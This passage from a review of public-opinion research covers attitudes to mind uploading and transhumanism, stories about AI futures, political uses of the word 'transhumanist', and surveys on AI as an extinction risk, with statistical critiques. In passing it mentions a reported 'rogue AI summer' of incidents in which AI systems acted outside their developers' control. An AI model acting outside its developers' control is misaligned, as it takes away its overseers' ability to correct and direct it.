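People prone to sexual disgust were more likely to condemn uploading, but those squeamish about germs and dirt were not, once the other traits were taken into account. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that uploading may seem to treat a person's essence as an object, and that sexual disgust is partly a response to being treated as one. Disgust may help to explain who objected, but most participants weren't very disgusted. When asked how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, they gave average ratings of 2.7 to 2.9 out of 7.

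Finnish women approved of uploading less than Finnish men did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for interest in science fiction. The study can't show whether science fiction makes people accept uploading by getting them used to it, or whether people who like such ideas read more science fiction. An experiment that gave science-fiction stories to a random half of a sample could begin to test this.

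One of the paper's conclusions looks wrong. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, and they infer that people don't see uploading as a form of suicide. But they describe a high score on their suicide scale as meaning that a person accepted suicide. If that is right, their figures show that people who accepted suicide also tended to accept uploading.

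### Rule-breakers, believers and a missing permit

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, gave the same story to 1,007 native English speakers recruited online. Some writers on AI safety had worried that callous people would be the keenest to upload themselves and gain power over others. The team therefore predicted, before collecting data, that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies would approve of uploading more. The link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends, and found a more robust link with approval.

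The correlation was still small, at 0.18, which means Machiavellianism accounted for about 3% of the differences in approval. Sexual disgust, with a correlation of −0.32, accounted for about 10%, and it still predicted lower approval after the researchers controlled for conservatism. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that the risk of selfish people exploiting the technology may not be trivial. That goes well beyond the evidence, because approving of a character in a story is very different from planning to upload oneself and seize power.

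The story may also have produced part of the result. In the published version, the scientist decides to experiment on himself partly because permits for human experiments would take too long. Participants rated whether he should be punished and whether the law should allow what he did. Someone might have no objection to uploading and still think scientists should get permits. People who are relaxed about bending rules, as Machiavellian people presumably are, would be more likely to judge him leniently. A version in which he had permission would separate views on uploading from views on breaking rules.

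The same 1,007 people had also answered questions about death and the meaning of life. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, compared their approval of the scientist on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Belief about life after death | Number of people | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is some | 340 | 3.91 |

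Laakasuo and colleagues think that believers may condemn mind uploading because they see it as a kind of suicide, or as taking a decision that belongs to God. This would agree with Pew's finding that religious people were much less likely to want brain chips. People who expect an afterlife also don't need a computer to provide one, but Laakasuo and colleagues point out that most people don't need glasses either, and they don't condemn those who wear them.

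Approval was also lower among people who agreed with statements such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters", whatever they believed about death. The researchers raise the possibility that people who expect to leave a legacy feel less need for another kind of immortality.

The average ratings were surprisingly mild. Even the believers' average was close to 4, the midpoint of the scale. The whole group averaged about 4.2, which indicates slight approval of the man, who had destroyed his own brain without a permit. But about two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics, and a more religious sample would probably have judged him more harshly. We can't tell from these studies what share of the public would approve of uploading.

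### Transhumanist beliefs among fans and students

Psychologists have also tried to measure the transhumanist outlook as a whole, not just views on uploading. In *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024) wrote ten statements and kept the five that worked best together. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is the average. The scale is internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.87.

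The researchers gave it to 6,840 people. Almost all were fans of some kind, and the rest were students at a university in east Texas. The fans liked anime (Japanese animation), *Star Wars*, or art about animals with human characteristics, whose fans call themselves furries. The average ratings, from highest to lowest, were:

- using technology to evolve humankind (4.90)
- using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities (4.59)
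- using gene therapies against ageing (4.31)
- uploading one's mind to a supercomputer before death (3.65)
- supporting cloning to extend life (3.37)

Even in a sample almost entirely of fans, mind uploading scored below the midpoint. All five statements favour technology, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high. It also isn't clear whether someone who agrees with "use gene therapies to ward against aging" wants to use them personally or thinks humanity should.

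| Group | Number | Average score | Men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Wars* fans | 236 | 4.77 | 5.00 | 4.48 |
| Furries | 1,507 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.47 |
| Anime fans | 4,770 | 4.12 | 4.24 | 3.74 |
| Students | 327 | 2.89 | 3.32 | 2.78 |

Brooks and colleagues expected *Star Wars* fans to score highest, because the films feature many cyborgs and fans pick up attitudes from one another. They suspect that furries scored nearly as high because many already imagine themselves in a different body.

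The paper reports that men scored significantly higher than others only among anime fans, and that the effect of gender may come mainly from that group. Sample size probably explains why the gap wasn't significant among *Star Wars* fans and students. It was about half a point in both groups, as it was among anime fans, but only 66 of the students were men, so a gap of that size could more easily be due to chance. Furries were the exception, with almost no gap.

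The fans don't represent the public. The researchers chose these groups partly because they expected them to like transhumanist ideas, and recruited them in online communities and at conventions, where the most committed fans gather. The whole sample averaged 25 years old and was about two-thirds men, and the researchers didn't check where people lived. Gender doesn't explain the difference between fans and students, since male anime fans scored 0.9 points higher than male students, and the gap among everyone else was about the same. The students weren't typical of Americans either. They came from a conservative area, four in five were not men, and the researchers didn't ask whether they were fans of anything.

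Brooks and colleagues also write that most of the public has never heard of transhumanism and tends to oppose it once informed. Their source is a qualitative study of students, which can't show what most people know.

The average score of 4.17 for all 6,840 people therefore depends mostly on whom the researchers recruited. If they had recruited 4,770 students and 327 anime fans, instead of the other way round, the average would have been about 3.4, even with the same attitudes within each group.

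## Stories about AI futures, and the political use of the word transhumanist

Science-fiction fans were keener on mind uploading than other people, which raises the question of whether stories shape what the wider public hopes and fears. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in Britain about eight common stories of what AI might do. Two of the stories are about living forever and turning into machines, so the survey can be used to compare transhumanist themes with the idea that computers might take over.

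### Four hopes and the fears that come with them

Cave and Dihal had argued in an earlier article that English-language stories about intelligent machines contain four main hopes, and that each hope brings a fear. The first hope is immortality, but someone who keeps extending their life may lose their identity and become more machine than human (inhumanity). The second is ease, or freedom from drudgery, but people may find that nobody needs their work (obsolescence). The third is gratification, or turning to AI for pleasure and company, but people may come to prefer machines to one another (alienation). The fourth is dominance, or military power through AI, but the machines may turn on their owners (uprising). Immortality and inhumanity make up the transhumanist pair, since they correspond to life extension and merging with machines.

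The market research firm GfK ran the survey online for the BBC. It invited all of its more than 20,000 panel members, and 1,078 completed it. The researchers weighted the answers to match the British population, though people interested in technology may still have been more likely to reply. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or weren't sure, got no further questions.

Everyone else described AI in their own words, read a definition of it, and then saw all eight stories in random order, without being told which were hopes and which were fears. They said whether they had come across each one in the media or in conversation. They also rated how they felt about it, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. In the table, "concerned" and "unlikely" mean scores of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean scores of 8 to 10.

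| Story | AI might… | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | make people too reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
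| Gratification | become the perfect friend, ready to meet every desire | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried, and immortality's four-point lead could be due to chance. Cave and colleagues had written the statement about the perfect friend to sound wholly positive, and were surprised that nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. They think people recognised, despite the cheerful wording, a future in which machines replace friends. They also acknowledge an oversight in the statement on obsolescence, which mentioned relationships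 as well as jobs and so overlaps with alienation.

The rating scale makes the results hard to compare with other surveys. Pew let people report worry and enthusiasm separately, but here the two feelings were at opposite ends of one scale, so a person who felt both strongly would probably have picked a number in the middle. Depending on the story, between 41% and 59% of people counted as neither excited nor concerned. This may be part of the reason why only 25% were excited about living forever, when 66% told Gao they would choose it. (The paper also gives immortality an average score of 7. Even if everybody had given the highest score in their band, the average would have been only 6.9, so the 7 is probably a mistake.)

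More than three times as many people had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans ("uprising") as had heard that AI might turn humans into machines ("inhumanity"). People were also two and a half times as likely to expect an uprising. In each age group, 20–23% thought an uprising would affect them in their own lifetime, compared with 7–9% for inhumanity. But once people had read the two statements, the gap in concern was fairly small, at 45% and 38%. Becoming a machine bothered plenty of people, but few seem to have heard of it in connection with AI. Several years before ChatGPT, the takeover story was already much better known than the transhumanist one, though "more powerful than us" is vague and doesn't mention extinction.

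### Whether films taught people to be afraid

Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 replied. A quarter mentioned robots, and 42% gave a definition the researchers considered plausible, involving computers that think, learn or decide. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety without being asked how they felt. Of these, 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question had just used its title, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues rightly call these numbers too small to support a conclusion. People can also pick up an idea from a film and forget where they got it, so the low count doesn't show that fiction had little influence.

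The survey could not have measured that influence. It didn't ask what people watched or read, and "in the media or in conversation" covers the news as well as films. Even if people who knew the uprising story had been more afraid, that might have been because anxious people paid more attention to it. To find out whether films cause fear, researchers would have to show a film to a random half of a sample, as others have since done with written warnings about AI.

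Differences between groups give a few conflicting hints about where people learn these stories. Men were more likely than women to have heard of immortality, dominance and uprising. The researchers suggest this is because science fiction was long aimed at teenage boys. But the survey found no significant difference between men and women for inhumanity, even though cyborgs are just as common in science fiction. Better-off and more educated people were more likely to know the uprising story (47%, against 39% of the rest). Cave and colleagues found this surprising, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with the Terminator robot. If those pictures were the main source of the story, one would expect poorer people to know it at least as well.

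The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, from a joint project with Cave's research centre in Cambridge, covers fictional and factual accounts of AI. Because its findings come from discussions, it can suggest how stories might influence people but can't measure the effect.

In October 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. People on Twitter replied with jokes and alarm, and several mentioned Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. It is hard to tell from these reactions whether the films made people afraid or just gave them a quick way to say that a jumping robot was unnerving.

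### Promise, doom and hype

Public figures describe much the same future in very different ways. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and blames people who would delay it for the deaths it could have prevented. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build AGI that won't wipe out humanity, so he wants research to stop indefinitely. Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine how it goes.

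Other people think the whole forecast is a sales pitch. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute, mocks chief executives who say that AGI will bring utopia "any day now" in return for trillions of dollars. Officials in the Trump administration have also been dismissive, but because they want AI to advance quickly. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering after one of its executives warned about AI's risks, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

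The anthropologist Beth Singler compares both the hopeful and the doom-laden stories about AI to religious visions of the apocalypse. In Christian tradition the end of the world is good news for the righteous, because God overthrows their oppressors and gives them perfect new bodies. Singler found a similar hope at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, attended by about 60 people, mostly young men. One speaker urged them to work on "phasing out suffering", partly by altering people to be happier from birth. Others looked forward to leaving the Earth in bodies that might no longer be recognisably human. Singler argues that such hopes come from anxiety about the world as it is, and that technology takes the role God used to have.

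Her example of despair comes from LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, perhaps even by torturing simulated copies of those who had already died. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and wrote that it had caused some readers psychological damage. Singler likens it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. Some forum members also saw the resemblance and said they had already come across the idea at Sunday school.

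Singler's comparison helps to explain why talk about AI so often sounds religious. It is a much weaker account of public opinion, because the people she studied were so unusual. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members, the average age was 28 and 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views. The resemblance to religion also can't show whether a prediction is wrong, since warnings about nuclear war describe a catastrophe and call for action too. At the conference, Singler told some of the transhumanists that their search for the ultimate good sounded like talk about God, and they strongly denied it.

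### "Transhumanist" as a charge on the American right

Some critics reject even the promise of a better humanity because they think the result would no longer be human. One is Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term who now presents the show *War Room*. In September 2022 he told a conservative student conference that people alive today would see "Human 2.0", and that those paying for it "want to be immortal". The transcript appears in Daily Kos' *At weekend hatefest, Bannon declares Biden's plan to end cancer is actually a plan to end humans*, a hostile post on a left-wing blog. Bannon claimed that President Biden's cancer research programme was a cover for this project. He also borrowed the name of the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites replace a country's population with immigrants, and said that the species being replaced was *homo sapiens*.

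Joe Allen, a *War Room* contributor and author of *Dark Aeon*, a book on the subject, makes the case in more detail. Blaze Media's *'The Emperor vs. the Twink'* describes a talk in which he presented Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as rivals building the same transhuman future. He pointed to Altman's backing for a company that screens embryos and to Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink. He called humanoid robots "algorithmic immigrants", and so, like Bannon, explained an unfamiliar idea through immigration, which his audience already had strong views about.

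Allen argues that Neuralink presents its implants as a treatment for paralysis and blindness, while Musk openly hopes that hundreds of millions of healthy people will have them. Americans also distinguish between these uses, and Pew found far more support for brain chips that treat paralysis than for chips that improve healthy people's thinking. Someone could therefore share Allen's unease about healthy people having implants without accepting his larger claim that Musk and Altman are building a future in which people must merge with machines or be left behind.

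Transhumanists usually answer such charges by appealing to people's freedom to choose, as Bostrom does. Social pressure can limit that freedom, and 65% of Swiss internet users expected cyborg products to create such pressure. The audience at Singler's conference raised another familiar objection, citing Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. The speaker who wanted to end suffering replied that Huxley had described a stagnant society. He thought low moods go with defeat and submission, so happier people would be more active citizens and harder to dominate.

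### The TESCREAL critique and a reply

Allen calls embryo screening "sanitized eugenics". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also make a charge of eugenics, although their politics have little in common with his. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping outlooks:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the movement around *Extropy* magazine
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon
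- cosmism, which looks forward to posthuman minds spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics

They coined it while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In an interview with the writer R. U. Sirius, Torres, a former longtermist, recalled first encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and being very critical of it.

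Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to AGI come from twentieth-century British and American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among the people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested properly.

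Brennan agrees that the label can help, since an outsider who reads Andreessen or Yudkowsky without knowing about transhumanism may miss the assumptions they share. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held all of them, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. In its summary of the paper, the organisation Globaia similarly cautions that not everyone linked to these ideologies accepts every part of them, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

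Torres also fears that people who care about trillions of future lives will be willing to sacrifice those alive now. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone doing so, and that climate change campaigns also ask people to make sacrifices for those not yet born. Large effective altruist funders also pay for work that helps people today. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy, while others will worry more about something else.

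Brennan seems right about this, at least for the general public. People can object to being killed without being longtermists. In Switzerland, 60% of internet users expected general AI to have bad effects on humanity, while no more than 21% agreed with any of the four statements about improving people, so most of those who feared AI can't have been transhumanists. The charge of eugenics is harder to dismiss when it concerns the people who run AI companies, because their beliefs influence what they build. But critics have to show both where an idea came from and that it changes what the companies do. Some harms, such as biased systems, could just as easily come from haste or a desire for profit.

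Brennan also criticizes Torres's call for technological innovation to slow down or stop completely, asking what would then happen to premature babies and to disabled people who depend on ventilators. This is a fair question about that proposal, but it doesn't apply to the paper's narrower one, which would leave medical technology alone.

### Babel and the Antichrist

Religious critics make a version of this charge. In *The Gospel of Transhumanism Leads Straight to Hell*, Dornik compares brain chips and gene editing to the serpent's promise in Genesis that people would be like gods. He wrote the post after chairing a panel at the Humanity First Summit. He describes AI as a tool that elites intend to use to monitor and replace everyone else, and calls it a new Tower of Babel, after the biblical tower whose builders tried to reach heaven.

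Pope Leo XIV used the same image in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, but his argument is much gentler. According to Secolo d'Italia's *Tra Babele e Gerusalemme* (2026), he contrasts Babel with the walls of Jerusalem, which a whole people rebuilt together. He writes that transhumanism pursues an enhanced and almost disembodied humanity, but he recognises in it a desire that Christians share, for a fuller life with less frailty and suffering. He rejects the method and offers the Incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus, as another way to that life.

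Secolo d'Italia, a conservative newspaper, says the condemnation of transhumanism is probably the centre of the encyclical. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, by contrast, says that most of the text is about the dangers of AI, including monopoly control, and what to do about them, and that the warnings about transhumanism continue a recent trend. The pope also insists that the Church isn't against technology. His position resembles that of people in Pew's focus groups who thought enhancement amounted to playing God, but he starts by granting that transhumanists want something good.

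Opponents of AI regulation also use religious language. *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* (Sanders, 2025) quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who is on the opposite side from Dornik, calling people who want to regulate AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

### The Pro-Human Assembly

In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, organised the statement. Transformer reports that the other signatories included Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Someone could sign the statement because they feared extinction, disliked billionaires or thought that only God should create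 minds.

The institute brought some of these people together in Washington on 15 September 2026 for the Pro-Human Assembly. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports an audience of nearly 300. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, warned that AI might escape human control and wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes". He also spoke of tens of millions of lost jobs and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China.

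Bannon spoke next and told the audience, "We're not doomers." He attacked the arrogance of technology leaders, but his proposals were mostly about China. He wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting American chips and to remove Chinese nationals from AI laboratories. Stan reports that Bannon also wanted the president to act without waiting for Congress. Both men thought somebody should restrain the AI companies, but the other speaker wanted a treaty with China.

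The name "Pro-Human" suits this alliance because it appeals both to people who fear losing their jobs and to people who fear being merged with machines. The institute's 33 principles for the movement are similarly broad. They include keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting people's freedom, and holding companies responsible for the harm they do. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped start the Cambridge centre for existential risk, also co-founded the institute. Bannon was therefore the guest of a group with roots in the circles that Gebru and Torres criticise.

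Sanders complained that the public had had "virtually no input" into AI. In an earlier British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" A politician can appeal to this feeling of having no say without mentioning transhumanism.

### Whether the charge has changed anyone's mind

None of these speeches, articles and papers contains data on whether calling AI companies transhumanist has changed public opinion. Earlier surveys don't resolve the question either. Support for brain chips fell in the United States between 2016 and 2021, but Pew had changed its description of the chip, and Bannon's speech came later. In Switzerland, firm refusals of cyborg products rose between 2023 and 2025, but several fears about them weakened over the same period, which would be surprising if a scare campaign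 had succeeded.

The influence may run mainly in the other direction. In 2016 highly religious Americans were already much less likely to want enhancements, and some compared brain chips to the mark of the beast even though Pew had not mentioned religion. Bannon and Dornik may be giving a name to an objection that much of their audience already had. A pollster could test this by describing the same AI law to two random halves of a sample and telling only one half that it would stop "transhumanists". The pollster could also ask that half what they thought the word meant.

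## An open question about human extinction, asked since 2022

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, but one of the few series is about human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public more aware of such dangers, has asked Americans five times to list three events, starting with the most probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The question is open and doesn't name AI, so it measures unprompted awareness.

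| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

### Who counts as aware

The Observatory finds its respondents through Prolific, an opt-in panel for paid studies. They have to be adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English. The Observatory gives the sample size as 300, but the early surveys were a little different. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes 500 people in December 2022, some of them Dutch, and Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes 350 Americans in April 2023. Both surveys were part of experiments on news coverage, though people answered the open question before seeing any of it. (The second article also calls the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% a growth of 178 percent. It is 78 percent.)

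Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" doesn't qualify. Everyone else counts as unaware. That label is misleading because it covers people who have read *Superintelligence* but think that nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are likelier causes of extinction. Someone who writes "robots" because of a film still counts as aware.

Readers of Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that people may know about the danger from AI but rank other dangers higher. The author agreed but doubted that this made much difference, since he thought very few people have three other serious worries about extinction. He may be right about serious worries, but when the research organisation Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults in summer 2024, the great majority filled all three spaces.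 Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%), while 9% named AI. With only three spaces, AI's share can also rise because people have stopped worrying about something else, such as pandemics.

### Whether the last rise could be chance

The share naming AI rose by 10 points between December 2025 and August 2026. Both figures have a sampling error, so the margin for the change is wider than the margin for either figure alone. For shares p₁ and p₂ from separate random samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the 95% interval for the change is

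(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With shares of 0.24 and 0.34 and 300 people in each survey, the square root is √(0.000608 + 0.000748), or 0.0368, and the margin is 7.2 points. The true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. If opinion hadn't changed, two random samples would differ by 10 points or more less than 1% of the time.

The same calculation works for the earlier steps, taking 300 people for every survey:

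| Period | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | +5 | 0 to +10 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | +3 | −2 to +8 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | +9 | +3 to +15 |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | +10 | +3 to +17 |
| Whole series | +27 | +21 to +33 |

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness has been rising faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. There is too little data to show this. Between April 2024 and December 2025 the share grew by 0.45 points a month, and at that pace it would have reached about 28% by August 2026. The survey found 34%, about 6 points more. But the projection depends on two earlier surveys that have their own errors, so the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 9 points. Awareness has probably risen since December, but it may have risen no faster than before.

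### What the interval leaves out

All of these intervals assume a random sample, which an opt-in panel can't provide. A reader of the Observatory's first paper warned that people on Prolific are quite liberal and well educated, and that 74% had voted for Biden over Trump. The Observatory doesn't report weighting its answers to correct for this. Weighting would also make the estimates less precise. If the loss were as large as in the Annenberg survey, the margin on the last rise would grow from 7.2 points to about 9.3, and the interval would only just exclude zero.

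A biased sample gives an accurate trend only if the people it overrepresents change their minds at the same rate as everyone else. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. With those figures, a sample with three liberals for every conservative would show a rise of 14 points, compared with 9 points in a sample with equal numbers of each. The Observatory asks a different question, but its series could exaggerate the national change in the same way.

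Two surveys in Britain suggest how much the choice of method can affect the result. Rethink Priorities also recruited through Prolific, but it weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other factors, and removed people who gave more than one nonsense answer. It found that 9% named AI. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives the Observatory's figure for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as 19%. This 10-point gap is as large as the rise from December to August, though the surveys may have taken place at different times, which could explain some of it.

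The Observatory acknowledges that some respondents don't take the questions seriously and that some contradict themselves. By 2026, some may also have been pasting the questions into a chatbot, which would quite likely put AI on its list. I know of no estimate of how often that happened here, but it would push the figure up over time and look just like growing awareness.

Coding also adds some uncertainty, because the published rule doesn't settle how to classify "machines" or "killer drones". About 102 people counted as aware in August and 72 in December. If nine of those 102 had been coded as not aware, the interval for the rise would include zero.

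These errors probably don't explain the whole trend, because they would have had to grow steadily for almost four years to produce a rise from 7% to 34%. The exact level is much less certain, and the author says that the 34% isn't very meaningful on its own.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 caused the rise

The author guesses that awareness rose because AI capabilities were improving faster, and because of what he calls the "rogue AI summer", a series of widely reported incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control.

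Events can change answers to this kind of question. In January 2022, YouGov found that 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% did, while the shares for other causes barely changed. Only 5% of Britons picked AI in 2016, but its share rose by ten points in 2023, when ChatGPT and experts' warnings about extinction were in the news (YouGov, 2023).

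The Observatory ran no survey between December and August, so the rise could have come in any of those eight months. Other polls give mixed evidence about when it happened. At the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, up from 36% in late 2024 (reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). Concern was therefore growing before the summer.

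The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned mostly the same people in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share expecting it to harm the country went from 42% to 39%. Both changes are within the range of chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby did rise, from 49% to 61%. These results don't rule out a sudden rise in late July or August, when the author's explanation would need one. Annenberg also didn't ask about extinction, and people could have begun to think of AI as a cause of extinction without becoming gloomier about its effects on the country.

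The explanation is plausible but untested. The Observatory could test it by asking people who name AI where they heard about the danger, and by repeating the extinction question every month or two. If news coverage caused the rise, the share naming AI might also fall when coverage does.

### Six answers from one month

In April 2023 three organisations asked Americans about AI and extinction in different ways. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 people on Prolific and statistically adjusted their answers to match the adult population. YouGov asked how concerned people were, and the Observatory ran the second survey in its series.

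| What people said | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| Worry a fair amount or more in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Named AI among three possible causes, unprompted | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
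| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is the single most likely cause, chosen from a list | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

The samples differed, but most of the spread from 4% to 46% surely comes from the questions.

YouGov names the danger in its question, and respondents can be concerned about AI and every other danger at once. Rethink Priorities also points out that "concerned" is ambiguous. It can mean that people think extinction is probable, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. YouGov found that 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about one, so concern doesn't always match perceived probability.

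Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and probability separately. It found that 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. In a follow-up later that year, Elsey and Moss again estimated that most adults didn't actively worry about AI. Worry was also more closely linked to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. That makes sense, since people can do more about a threatened job than about extinction.

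The 4% comes from a question that allowed only one choice, and 42% chose nuclear war. The 4% therefore leaves out anyone who would have put AI second. It shows how far AI was from the top of the list in 2023, but it can't be compared with the Observatory's 34% to conclude that the share grew more than eightfold.

Questions that limit how many dangers people can pick can even reverse the difference between political groups. When YouGov (2025) let Americans pick up to three causes of extinction from a list in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer picks left. Rethink Priorities suspected something similar in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform seemed the most likely to name AI. Yet by September 2026, American liberals were much more likely than conservatives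 to say they were concerned about AI.

### Remembering AI and recognising it

In Britain, more people picked AI from a list than named it unprompted, as one would expect. About 17% picked it from YouGov's list in 2023, and 9% named it unprompted a year later. The opposite was true in the United States, where 16% picked it from the list in August 2025 and 24% named it unprompted to the Observatory that December.

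This is partly because the Observatory asks for three causes, while Americans who picked anything from YouGov's list picked about 2.3 on average. But the number of answers differed by much the same amount in the British surveys, and there the list still produced the higher figure for AI. It seems more likely that the Observatory's respondents think about AI more than other Americans do, or that awareness grew quickly in those four months.

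Embarrassment may also affect people's answers. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people think of AI but leave it out because it might look silly, and that seeing it on a list reassures them. In 2023 it looked for signs of this by asking Americans how many others believed that extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they believed it themselves. People may have been hiding their own views, or they may just have overestimated how many others held that belief. If embarrassment did keep people from mentioning AI, part of the rise the Observatory found could come from people who already had the fear and have become more willing to write it down.

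Someone who names AI as a cause of human extinction may still not care much about it as a political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI there. Most of the voters who ranked AI in their top two must therefore have had some other reason.

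## The American polls of September 2026

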